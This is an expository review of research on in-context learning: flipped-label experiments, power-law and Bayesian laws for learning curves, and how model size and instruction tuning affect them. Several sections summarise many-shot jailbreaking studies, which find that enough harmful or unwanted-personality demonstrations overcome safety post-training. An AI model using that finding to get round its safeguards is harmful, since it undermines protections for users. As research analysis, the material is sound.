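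Krishna Kumar describes such answers as incoherent because they match neither the true labels nor the flipped ones. This description fits better when a task has more than two labels, because with only two, every valid answer matches one or the other. For news articles with four possible topics, he shifted each label to the next topic in a fixed cycle. The same Llama model then gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8%, so about 35% of its answers matched neither. The demonstrations mostly confused the model in this case, and it followed the shifted labels less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

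Some small models did override their priors on two-label tasks. The version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning fell to 37.4% accuracy on the short film reviews, so it gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time. Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell to 35.9% on hate speech. Both results are below chance by the test that Lu and colleagues applied to much larger models.

Krishna Kumar's results for three sizes of Gemma 3, all instruction-tuned, can also be used to test the claim about size directly. The table gives accuracy against the true labels after eight demonstrations with correct labels and after eight with flipped labels.

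| Task | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2 → 66.9 | 90.7 → 81.6 | 93.1 → 63.0 |
| Long film reviews | 83.2 → 59.2 | 92.2 → 81.1 | 95.0 → 57.4 |
| Hate speech | 73.0 → 35.9 | 69.1 → 57.3 | 75.1 → 43.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 65.6 → 55.3 | 80.0 → 74.7 | 81.4 → 62.7 |
| Paraphrases | 65.7 → 49.5 | 72.5 → 59.3 | 78.0 → 72.2 |

The effect of flipping labels doesn't grow steadily with model size over this range, so size is a poor guide to whether a model will follow flipped labels. The 12-billion-parameter model has the largest drop on three tasks, and the smallest model has the largest drop on the other two. The middle model changes its answers least on every task except paraphrases.

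Instruction tuning predicts somewhat better than model size whether a model will follow flipped labels. The two versions of Llama 3.1 have the same number of parameters, and the one without instruction tuning had lower accuracy with flipped labels on four of the five two-label tasks. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for PaLM. At least six of the eight models Krishna Kumar chose had instruction tuning, so that choice made flipping less likely.

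### Flipped tasks at 1 billion parameters

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion about models smaller than most of Krishna Kumar's. They tested seven models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, which use attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Two were state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary, and two were hybrids.

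Wang and colleagues took 16 classification datasets and consistently replaced the correct label with an incorrect one, in both the demonstrations and the test questions, so a higher score means that a model followed the new rule. All seven models improved as the number of demonstrations rose to 32, and the researchers concluded that each could learn associations that contradict its training.

The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels. Unlike accuracy, it penalises a model for always giving the same answer. On a task with two equally common labels, such a model would score about 33%.

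| Model | True labels, no demonstrations | Flipped labels, no demonstrations | Flipped labels, 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (transformer) | 33.8 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (transformer) | 27.7 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B (transformer) | 28.7 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 34.5 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| Mamba-1.4B (state-space) | 34.6 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
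| Mamba2-1.3B (state-space) | 34.1 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

The models learned something, since every score in the last column is higher than the one before it. But the first two columns show that they had little to override. Without demonstrations, six of the seven models scored higher on the flipped labels than on the true ones. A model with a strong prior for the true labels would have scored much lower on the flipped ones.

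Even the final scores are low, and none of the models came close to mastering the flipped rule. As a rough comparison, random guessing on a balanced two-label task would give a macro-F1 of about 50%, though the datasets vary in their number of labels and their balance.

### Why the tasks matter

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the disagreement, because a model learns a flipped rule more easily when it has no strong tendency to follow the original one. The most striking failures Krishna Kumar reports are on film reviews, which the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama labelled correctly more than 90% of the time without demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used tasks that models of about 1 billion parameters could barely do, such as checking claims about the climate, matching medical questions, and detecting a tweet's stance on atheism or feminism.

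The hate speech results fit this explanation. Without demonstrations, Krishna Kumar's eight models were only 30% to 68% accurate on that task, and with eight flipped demonstrations, four of the models fell below 50%. None fell below 50% on duplicate questions, although several had been just as weak there without demonstrations. The instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters improved on duplicate questions, from 40.6% accuracy without demonstrations to 71.6% with eight flipped ones.

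So a low score without demonstrations doesn't always indicate a weak prior. The Llama model may have been able to recognise duplicate questions but misinterpreted the prompt. Even with every label wrong, the demonstrations could have clarified the task and the form of the answer, and the model could then have relied on its prior. A better measure of the prior would be the model's accuracy after a few correct demonstrations, or the probabilities it gives to the two labels.

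Krishna Kumar's prompts were also different. Each began with an instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review as "POS" or "NEG", so to follow the flipped labels a model had to go against a direct statement of the task as well as the labels' meanings. The prompts contained at most eight demonstrations, compared with 32 in the experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

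Eight demonstrations may have been too few. On short film reviews with flipped labels, the accuracy of the Llama model without instruction tuning was 78.5% after one demonstration, 83.4% after two, 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight. Most of the change came between four and eight, and nothing suggests it would have stopped there. Agarwal and colleagues reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) that prompts with hundreds of demonstrations can overcome pretraining biases, although Krishna Kumar cites their paper as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with that many. Results at 8 or 32 shots can't show whether a small model would never follow the flipped rule or would need more demonstrations to do so.

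## Power laws fitted to models of different sizes

A researcher needs a formula for a small model's learning curve to predict how it would respond to 300 flipped demonstrations. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) fitted such formulas to Anthropic's models. The paper is mainly about unwanted behaviour, but it also covers ordinary tasks and proposes a single formula for the effects of shots and model size. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and other researchers have since tested parts of the analysis.

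### Ordinary tasks

Anil and colleagues tested the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 on six datasets, including TriviaQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people into common misconceptions). They put a long series of questions and answers in one prompt and recorded the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each answer. The earlier pairs serve as demonstrations for each new question, so the hundredth answer comes after 99 demonstrations and a single prompt gives a complete learning curve. They repeated this with other stretches of a shuffled list and averaged the results.

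On all six datasets, NLL fell roughly as a power law in the number of shots, the same form that Kaplan and colleagues found for token position in ordinary text. On a log-log plot, a power law without a floor is a straight line with steepness α, while a floor makes the line flatten on the right. The NLL of unwanted answers followed the same pattern, and safety training raised its starting level but did not reduce the exponent.

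The six ordinary curves all come from one model, so they can't show an effect of size. Anil and colleagues used other models and a modified formula to study that effect.

### A law that works near zero shots

Besides being undefined at zero shots, the plain power law can be badly wrong at one or two, because it predicts that the curve is highest and steepest there, whereas a real model starts from a finite NLL and may improve slowly at first. Anil and colleagues therefore proposed a bounded power law:

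NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + F

At zero shots, the part in brackets equals 1, so the NLL is C + F. When n is much larger than n_c, the 1 hardly matters and the curve becomes an ordinary power law with exponent α. The new parameter n_c is roughly the number of shots at which the curve changes to this power law. Including it shifts an ordinary power law by n_c shots, as if the model had seen that many demonstrations before the prompt began.

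The table compares a bounded law with the plain law it approaches at large n. Both have an exponent of 0.5 and no floor.

| Shots | Plain law, 3.16·n^(−0.5) | Bounded law, (1 + n/10)^(−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bend can distort comparisons of learning rates. Someone who measured the bounded curve only at 1 and 10 shots and drew a straight line on a logarithmic plot would estimate an exponent of 0.13 instead of 0.5. This method would also give different exponents for two models with the same α but different values of n_c.

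Anil and colleagues fitted the bounded law to models of four sizes on a personality test and found that it described the curves well even with few in-context examples. They acknowledged that the law might fit better only because it has an extra parameter.

Later tests give the bounded power law only modest support. Arora and colleagues compared several laws on seven openly available Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The typical error, as a share of the average probability, was 16.4% for the bounded power law and 16.8% for the plain power law, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant.

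They also trained small models on synthetic data, fitted each law to the first 5% of every learning curve, and used it to predict the rest. The bounded law did worst, with an error of 11.4%, against 6.2% for the plain law and 4.9% for a law based on Bayesian reasoning. The early part of a curve contains little information about where the curve will end, and an extra parameter gives the fit more freedom to get the endpoint wrong. A law that describes a whole curve well may therefore still predict poorly at hundreds of shots.

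### One formula for shots and size

Anil and colleagues then replaced the floor with a term that depends on model size:

NLL = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The shot term on the left is the bounded law without its floor. The size term on the right has the same form, with the number of parameters, N, in place of the number of shots. It doesn't change as the prompt gets longer, so it acts as the floor for a given model.

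This joint law, fitted to four models with up to 52 billion parameters from an older line than Claude 2.0, closely matched the results on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Fitting the joint law is a more demanding test than fitting each model separately, because it has only six adjustable parameters, while four separate bounded laws would have 16 in total.

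It stays this simple by making the strong assumption that C_n, n_c and α_n are the same for every model. Under this assumption, a given set of demonstrations lowers every model's NLL by the same amount, so a larger model has the same lead at 0, 10 and 100 shots. This resembles the nearly constant gain that Olsson and colleagues measured in ordinary text.

The joint law can't hold for arbitrarily large models. Its size term approaches zero as N grows, so it implies that an enormous model with enough demonstrations would predict every answer with certainty. But most TruthfulQA questions have answers with many possible wordings, and no model could always guess the exact one. A complete formula would need another constant for this uncertainty. Leaving it out may not have affected the fit much for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

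The curves also partly measure how well a model predicts the wording of solutions. On GSM8K, Anil and colleagues' equal-NLL lines range from 70 to 170 nats per answer. If a worked solution has 100 tokens, 70 nats means the model gives each token a probability of about one half on average. Some of the improvement with more shots may come from learning how solutions are written rather than how to do the mathematics.

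The curves are also short by the standards of many-shot prompts. Those for GSM8K stop before 32 shots and those for TruthfulQA before 256.

### Trading size for shots

The joint law implies a trade-off, since a smaller model can reach the same NLL as a larger one if it gets more demonstrations. Anil and colleagues drew this as lines of equal NLL on a plot of model size against shots. Solving the formula for n gives the number of shots a model needs:

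n = n_c·[((target NLL − floor)/C_n)^(−1/α_n) − 1]

In an invented example, a small model has a floor of 0.5 and a large one has a floor of 0.3. Both have the shot term (1 + n/10)^(−0.5), so they learn from demonstrations in the same way. The small model reaches an NLL of 0.8 when its shot term falls to 0.3, which takes about 101 shots. The large model's shot term only has to fall to 0.5, which takes 30 shots.

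| Target NLL | Shots for the small model | Shots for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | about 10 |
| 0.8 | about 101 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 990 | about 101 |
| 0.5 | never reaches it | 240 |

The large model needs about a third as many shots as the small model to reach the two easier targets, and about a tenth as many to reach 0.6. The small model cannot reach 0.5 with any number of shots, because it can only approach its floor.

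In the first section's example, where all floors were zero, a larger model's advantage grew as the target became stricter only if the model had a higher exponent. Here, a lower floor also makes the advantage grow. So a researcher who doesn't know the floors can't conclude that a larger model learns at a higher rate, even from shot counts at several targets.

According to the joint law, size can't replace demonstrations either. With 30 shots, the shot term in the example is 0.5, so no model, however large, can have an NLL below 0.5. This is hard to believe as a general rule, because a larger model might already know a task that a smaller one has to infer from the prompt. In that case, the larger model's shot term should be smaller from the start.

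### Does the exponent depend on size?

The joint law has the same exponent for shots at every model size, which Anil and colleagues call its main advantage. This conflicts with a claim in the main text of the same paper. There, they fitted a separate power law to each of five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled from "tiny" to "huge", and report that larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer shots to reach a given probability.

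These results come from different experiments. The main-text comparison measured unwanted answers from models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. The joint law was fitted to older models answering ordinary questions. Size may raise the exponent for some kinds of answer and not for others.

The personality test partly supports this. Anil and colleagues report that the joint law did not seem to hold there, although separate bounded laws fit the four models. The test consists of yes-or-no questions, on which NLL can fall close to zero once a model has picked up the pattern. If models of several sizes all approach zero, their floors must all be near zero, and the joint law would predict nearly identical curves. Any difference between sizes would have to come from the exponent, the starting level or n_c, which the joint law keeps fixed across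 sizes. The joint law's failure shows that size affects more than the floor on this test, but not which of the other three parameters it affects.

Lower floors may also partly explain the larger exponents. In the invented example above, the small model's NLL falls from 1.21 at 10 shots to 0.80 at 100, and the large model's falls from 1.01 to 0.60. Straight lines through these points on a logarithmic plot have slopes of 0.18 and 0.22, so the large model appears to learn faster even though the true exponent is 0.5 for both. The power law in the main text includes a floor, so a fit can avoid this error, but only if the curves extend far enough to show where they flatten out.

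On ordinary tasks, the evidence from Anthropic's models favours a lower floor in larger models over a higher rate of learning. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the exponent rose with model size on ordinary text.

### A toy model of averaging over shots

Anil and colleagues also asked why learning curves should follow power laws at all, and analysed a simplified transformer in which they do. It works in three stages:

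1. The early layers summarise each demonstration as a list of numbers stored at its last token.
2. A single attention head averages these summaries, giving equal weight to every demonstration.
3. The later layers use the average and the new question to produce an answer.

Each demonstration is a random sample from the task, so the average over n demonstrations contains random error, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Its effect on the model's performance shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, because errors in opposite directions have opposite effects that cancel out to a first approximation, and the remaining effect depends on the square of the error.

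Suppose that when an average has error h, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.9 − 0.4·h², and that h² averages 1/n. The expected probability is then 0.86 with 10 shots, 0.88 with 20 and 0.896 with 100. Doubling the number of shots halves the gap to 0.9, which corresponds to α = 1. If the limiting probability is above zero, the NLL approaches its limit at the same rate.

In the toy model, the exponent is 1 however many parameters the model has. A larger model might produce more consistent summaries, which would reduce the multiplier C, or make better use of the average, which would lower the floor. But its size wouldn't change the exponent, so the toy model can't explain why larger models would have larger exponents. Shi and colleagues' model with a single attention layer has the same property.

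An exponent of 1 is also about twice the exponent that Xiong and colleagues' fit to ordinary text implies for their largest model, though their fit uses the number of tokens rather than the number of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models use this mechanism, leaving that to future work.

Arora and colleagues argue that they don't. The toy model predicts a plain power law, and laws that level off at both ends fit real models better. This objection is weaker than it sounds, partly because the differences in fit were small. In addition, Anil and colleagues describe a second source of power laws that does level off at zero shots. An attention head also gives some weight to the token that marks the start of the text, and this weight falls as demonstrations are added. If a demonstration's attention score exceeds the start token's by δ, the start token's share is

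1 / (1 + n/n_c), with n_c = e^(−δ)

This is the bounded law with an exponent of 1. It removes the problem near zero shots, but it still gives every model the same exponent.

Other explanations don't depend on averaging. For instance, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reconciles power-law curves with Bayesian reasoning by assuming that each new demonstration adds less evidence than the last.

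### Exponents that come from the data

Models can produce similar power laws on tasks that have little to do with language. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave Llama models series of numbers, typically about a thousand per series, generated by rules that the prompt didn't state. In some series, each number depended on the previous one according to randomly chosen probabilities, so the model could not have memorised the rule. Liu and colleagues compared the model's predicted probabilities for the next number with the true ones.

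For most of the systems, the error fell roughly as a power law in the length of the series. The main results come from a model with 13 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter version sometimes had a lower error, but Liu and colleagues saw no qualitative difference. Some simple statistical methods had similar curves, including one that just counts how often each number follows another. Such a method can improve without a large network because more data makes its estimates less noisy.

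Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, obtained a power law from an even simpler procedure, which has no trained parameters. To forecast a series, the procedure finds the earlier stretch that most resembles the latest one and copies what came next. A longer series is more likely to contain a close match, so forecasts improve as the series grows.

The rate of improvement depends on the system that produced the series. Doubling the number of observations roughly halves the typical distance to the nearest match if the system's states lie along a line, but reduces it by only about 21% if they fill a three-dimensional space. Zhang and Gilpin therefore link the exponent to the system's fractal dimension, which measures how fully its states fill space.

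If the same is true of ordinary tasks, the exponent for shots would depend mainly on the task, and models of different sizes would share it, as the joint law assumes. But a series from a physical system is much more regular than trivia questions, most of which can't be answered by copying the closest match. These experiments show that an exponent can come from the data, but they leave open whether model size can also change it.

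### Other joint laws

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives a formula much like the joint law by analysing a simplified transformer that learns to predict numbers from examples in its context. When the statistical structure of the inputs varies from one context to the next, this model's loss is a sum of separate power laws, one each for training time, width, depth and the number of examples. Width and depth are two components of model size, and neither appears in the term for the number of examples, so larger models have a lower floor and the same exponent, as in the joint law.

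When the inputs have the same structure in every context, however, extra depth helps only if the context is limited. With unlimited examples, a single layer does as well as any number of layers. In the simplest version, without noise, an infinitely deep model reaches zero error with only as many examples as the inputs have dimensions, while a one-layer model's error is still approaching zero at that point. Depth therefore changes how many examples the model needs but not its error floor, which is the opposite of what the joint law assumes. In theory, depth can have either effect, depending on how varied the training tasks are.

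Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, took a different approach, multiplying the two effects instead of adding them. Leaving out a penalty for prompts that exceed the context window, their formula is

score = [1 − exp(−A·(compute/c₁)^a)] × [1 − exp(−B·(context/c₂)^b)]

Here compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, which grows with the model's size and the amount of training data. Context is the length of the prompt in tokens, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. The score is accuracy for questions and, for translations, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Montgomery and colleagues chose a product because they expected extra context to help only as far as a model can use it.

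Suppose the first factor is 0.4 for a small model and 0.8 for a large one, and that added demonstrations raise the second factor from 0.5 to 0.75. The small model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the large model's from 0.4 to 0.6. The large model gains twice as many points, but both scores rise by 50%. Both models need the same amount of context to reach any given share of their maximum score. Under the additive law, both models would instead gain the same number of points.

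Montgomery and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using up to 511 demonstrations. The average error was 1 percentage point for arithmetic, 3.7 for common-sense questions and 0.7 for translation. The formula also predicted the scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 within about 3 points on all three tasks. It was less reliable for other model families, and underestimated the score of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on common-sense questions by 26 points.

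The fitted exponent for context, b, ranged from 0.56 for arithmetic to 2.97 for translation, but within a task the formula gives every model the same b. The good fits show that a shared exponent is adequate for these models, but Montgomery and colleagues didn't compare this formula with one in which b depends on size. The two models they fitted differed only about twofold in training compute, so a small effect of size would have been hard to detect.

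### How well the data determine the exponent

A close fit doesn't guarantee that the fitted numbers are right, because different combinations of parameters can produce almost the same curve. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) warns that fitting all seven parameters of a related law at once, even with 100 training configurations, can make the exponents sensitive to noise and the predictions unreliable outside the measured range. Three of the joint law's six parameters describe size, and Anil and colleagues had only four model sizes from which to estimate them.

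The bounded law for a single model has the same weakness. Both invented curves below follow that law. Curve A is the small model from the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of 0.5. Curve B has an exponent of 0.8 and a floor of 0.62, with C = 0.88 and n_c = 15.6.

| Shots | Curve A (α = 0.5) | Curve B (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
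| 128 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Up to 128 shots, the curves never differ by more than 0.01, so a little noise would make them indistinguishable. Yet one exponent is 60% larger than the other, and only curve A ever reaches an NLL of 0.6, after 990 shots. An experimenter who fitted curve A to one model and curve B to another could report a large difference in learning speed between two models that behaved almost identically.

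Longer curves would help, as would repeating the fits on resampled data to see how much the exponents change. It would also help to fit all model sizes together, once with a shared exponent and once with separate ones, and check which fit better predicts results for shot counts or model sizes that were left out.

Outside researchers can't easily do this with the models that Anil and colleagues used. All of them came from one developer, and the paper labels them "tiny", "large" and so on without giving their parameter counts. The main-text comparison therefore shows the order of the exponents but not how much they rise when model size doubles. One comparison has five models and the other has four, so a single unusual model could strongly affect the apparent trend.

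## A Bayesian account of the learning curve

Researchers mostly choose power laws because they fit measured curves, so it is hard to know what a change in α or n_c means about a model. Arora and colleagues instead derived their law from a theory of learning, Bayesian inference. It has separate parameters for the prior and for learning efficiency, K, which is how much evidence a model draws from each demonstration. A good fit could therefore show whether a larger model needs fewer demonstrations because it learns more from each one or because it starts with a higher prior probability for the task.

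### Deriving the law

Suppose a model considers only two tasks: the target, which the demonstrations follow, and an alternative, which stands for whatever the model would otherwise do. The model gives the target a prior probability of ρ and the alternative 1 − ρ. A demonstration has probability P⁺ under the target and a lower probability, P⁻, under the alternative.

By Bayes' theorem, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the target by the likelihood ratio, P⁺/P⁻. After n demonstrations,

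odds = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × (P⁺/P⁻)^n

The model doesn't then commit to the likelier task. Its prediction is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the current probability of each task:

probability = w·P⁺ + (1 − w)·P⁻, with w = odds/(1 + odds)

Unlike the plain power law, this formula works at zero shots, because the weights then equal the priors. As n grows, the prediction approaches P⁺.

Real demonstrations have several tokens, and some are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by K. If K is 0.1, ten demonstrations shift the odds as much as one would with K = 1. Replacing n with Kn and combining the two formulas gives the law they fitted:

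probability = [ρ·(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)·(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ·(P⁺)^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)·(P⁻)^(Kn)]

The full version allows any number of tasks, with a separate probability for how well each task explains every other task's examples. For five tasks, it has 31 parameters. Arora and colleagues reduced these to 16 by merging most of the probabilities for mismatched tasks, so the version for any single task has the two-task form above.

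The proof assumes that all the demonstrations are identical, but the demonstrations in any useful prompt differ. The law therefore describes an average curve, as power laws do, and K has to account for the differences between demonstrations.

### How efficiency can cancel a low prior

Setting the odds to 1 gives the number of shots at which the model considers the two tasks equally likely:

n = ln[(1 − ρ)/ρ] / [K·ln(P⁺/P⁻)]

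Suppose, as an invented example, that P⁺ is 0.9, P⁻ is 0.6 and K is 0.1. If the target task has a prior of 1%, the odds become even at about 113 shots. The table shows how the predicted probability of the correct answer changes when the prior is a hundred times lower, and when K is also doubled.

| Shots | Prior 1%, K = 0.1 | Prior 0.01%, K = 0.1 | Prior 0.01%, K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.603 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
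| 50 | 0.621 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| 100 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 0.675 |
| 150 | 0.845 | 0.613 | 0.885 |
| 200 | 0.891 | 0.675 | 0.900 |
| 300 | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Even odds at | about 113 | about 227 | about 114 |

Lowering the prior a hundredfold only doubles the number of shots needed, because each demonstration multiplies the odds. With K = 0.1, the odds double every 17 shots. A learner that is twice as efficient needs the original number of shots, even with the lower prior.

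The two learners that reach even odds at about the same point still have different curves. The more efficient one is behind at 100 shots and ahead at 150. Its curve is nearly flat for the first 50 shots, so an experimenter who stopped there would see little sign of the later rise.

The learning curve also levels off much more abruptly under the Bayesian law than under a power law. The gap to the final probability eventually shrinks by a fixed percentage with each additional shot, whereas under a power law the NLL above the floor shrinks by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the shots.

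### Small models trained on an artificial language

Arora and colleagues tested the law on data with known properties by training small models with GPT-2's design on an artificial language that Xie and colleagues had devised. Its text comes from five hidden Markov models, which generate symbols by moving at random between unseen states. Each hidden Markov model serves as a task. The training text used all five equally often, so a model that had learned the right prior would assign each task a probability of 20%.

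Each demonstration was a run of 3, 5, 8 or 10 symbols, and all the runs in a prompt came from the same generator. Arora and colleagues recorded the model's probability for the correct last symbol of each run. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be.

The models had 1 to 16 layers and 8 million to 114 million parameters. Each received about the same amount of training compute, so the one-layer model made 80 passes through the data and the 16-layer model made only 5. When Arora and colleagues instead gave every model the same number of passes, the smallest ones were badly undertrained, which exaggerated the effects of size in the later fine-tuning experiments.

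Models with one or two layers showed no in-context learning on this task. General ability to predict the language doesn't fully explain this, since the two-layer model's loss on new text (1.348) was close to that of the three-layer model (1.341), which did learn from demonstrations.

Among the deeper models, K generally increased with the length of the demonstrations, especially in the larger models. Longer demonstrations contain more evidence about which generator produced them, and the larger models seem to have used it better. This is some evidence that size raises efficiency, but the models had at most 114 million parameters, and the effect depends on the length of the demonstrations.

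### How well the law extrapolates

As mentioned in the previous section, the Bayesian law was the most accurate at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but this advantage mostly disappeared once the fits could use the first 10%. The errors below are percentages of the average probability.

| Layers | Bayesian law, first 5% | Power law, first 5% | Bayesian law, first 10% | Power law, first 10% |
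|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

With 10% of the curve, the Bayesian law was still better for the two shallowest models, but the power law was better for the three larger ones.

The Bayesian law's lead also depends on how Arora and colleagues simplified it. A version that merged the probabilities differently had an error of 6.0% when predicting from the first 5% of the curve, about the same as the power law. The full version, which follows the theory most closely, had an error of 18.2%, the highest of any law they tried. The simplified law's success may therefore come as much from having few parameters as from Bayes' theorem.

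### Fine-tuning and the prior

Arora and colleagues next fine-tuned the small models on text from only one of the five generators. After a certain amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior moved abruptly towards that generator. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened, so the same amount changed their priors less. The probabilities the models gave to each generator's own symbols, which correspond to P⁺, began to change after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every model size.

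This could make a larger model look like a faster learner when it isn't. Suppose two models have the same K of 0.1, and fine-tuning meant to suppress a task lowers the task's prior to 0.01% in the small model but only to 1% in the large one. With the other values from the earlier example, the large model would return to the task after 113 demonstrations and the small one after 227. The large model would need about half as many demonstrations only because the fine-tuning had affected it less.

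Some post-training does not act mainly on the prior. Arora and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one to prefer and one to avoid. This lowered the probabilities the models gave to every generator's own symbols, including the preferred generator's. All the laws fitted the learning curves less well as this training continued.

### Seven models with up to 405 billion parameters

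The seven Gemma and Llama models from the previous section were all instruction-tuned. Arora and colleagues tested them on logical reasoning, true-or-false statements, three sets of yes-or-no personality questions, and harmful requests. They filled each model's context window, about 4,000 tokens for Gemma and 8,000 for Llama, but discarded the last tenth because many models performed worse there.

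The Bayesian law had an average error of 16.3%, slightly below the errors of the plain and bounded power laws, but neither difference was statistically significant. A logistic curve, S-shaped in the logarithm of the number of shots, had an error of 16.0%, significantly lower than the Bayesian law's, though it isn't based on a theory of learning.

The harmful requests dominate these averages. The Bayesian law's error on them ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. On the other five sets, all four laws had average errors of about 7% and the Bayesian law's small lead over the power laws disappeared, so the shape of the curve gives little reason to prefer one law over the others.

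The published fits of the law also leave open the main question about size, which is whether efficiency rises between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues chart K for the small synthetic models, but for real models they list it only for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which are the same size.

### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

The Base version has had only pretraining, and the Instruct version has also had post-training. Arora and colleagues found that Instruct had lower priors for harmful answers and for the three unwanted personalities. But with enough demonstrations, the fitted probability of the unwanted task approached 1 in both versions. They concluded that post-training reduces the prior for unwanted behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from the prompt.

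Their fitted parameters are less clear-cut than this conclusion. In the next table, P⁺ is the probability the model would give to the demonstrated kind of answer once it was certain of the task. The personality rows show ranges because Arora and colleagues fitted each trait together with its opposite.

| Questions | K, Base | K, Instruct | P⁺, Base | P⁺, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
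| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| True or false | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

If post-training changed only the prior, K and P⁺ would be the same in both versions. On harmful requests, P⁺ is less than half as high in Instruct, so even a model certain of the task would start a compliant answer less often. On personality questions, K is less than half as high in Instruct, but P⁺ is much higher.

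A lower K doesn't necessarily mean slower learning. Each demonstration adds K·ln(P⁺/P⁻) to the log odds, so the contrast between the tasks matters as much as K. Suppose P⁻ on the Machiavellianism questions were 0.5 for Base and 0.1 for Instruct. A demonstration would then add 0.03 for Base and 0.15 for Instruct, even though Instruct's K is lower. This fits the measured curves, in which Instruct generally learned better than Base except on harmful requests. Similarly, a larger model might have a lower fitted K without learning more slowly, if it separates the tasks more sharply.

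### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well. In the Bayesian law from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, each demonstration adds less evidence than the last, and the log odds equal a prior term plus an amount proportional to n^(1−α), where n is the number of demonstrations.

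This means a low prior takes more demonstrations to overcome. If α is 0.5, twice as much evidence takes four times as many demonstrations. A model that reached even odds at 113 shots with a prior of 1% would need about 455 with a prior of 0.01%, instead of the 227 it would need if evidence grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Doubling the evidence from each demonstration would still reduce the 455 to about 114.

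Activation steering, which directly alters a language model's internal activity, shifted the learning curves as a change in the prior would. The Bayesian model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on five sets of personality questions. The three language models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to estimate the effect of size.

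### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian account without relying on the shape of a learning curve. They illustrate their test with a drug trial of 100 patients in which the results for 50 are known. A model could predict the next patient's result directly, or it could first invent results for other patients whose results are missing. Invented results provide no new information, so on average they should not change the prediction, a requirement called the martingale property.

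For example, suppose 7 of the first 10 patients have recovered, and a Bayesian forecaster initially considered every recovery rate equally likely. The forecaster gives the next patient a 66.7% chance of recovery. Inventing a patient who recovers would raise the forecast to 69.2%, and inventing one who doesn't would lower it to 61.5%. The invented patient recovers two-thirds of the time, so the average forecast is still 66.7%.

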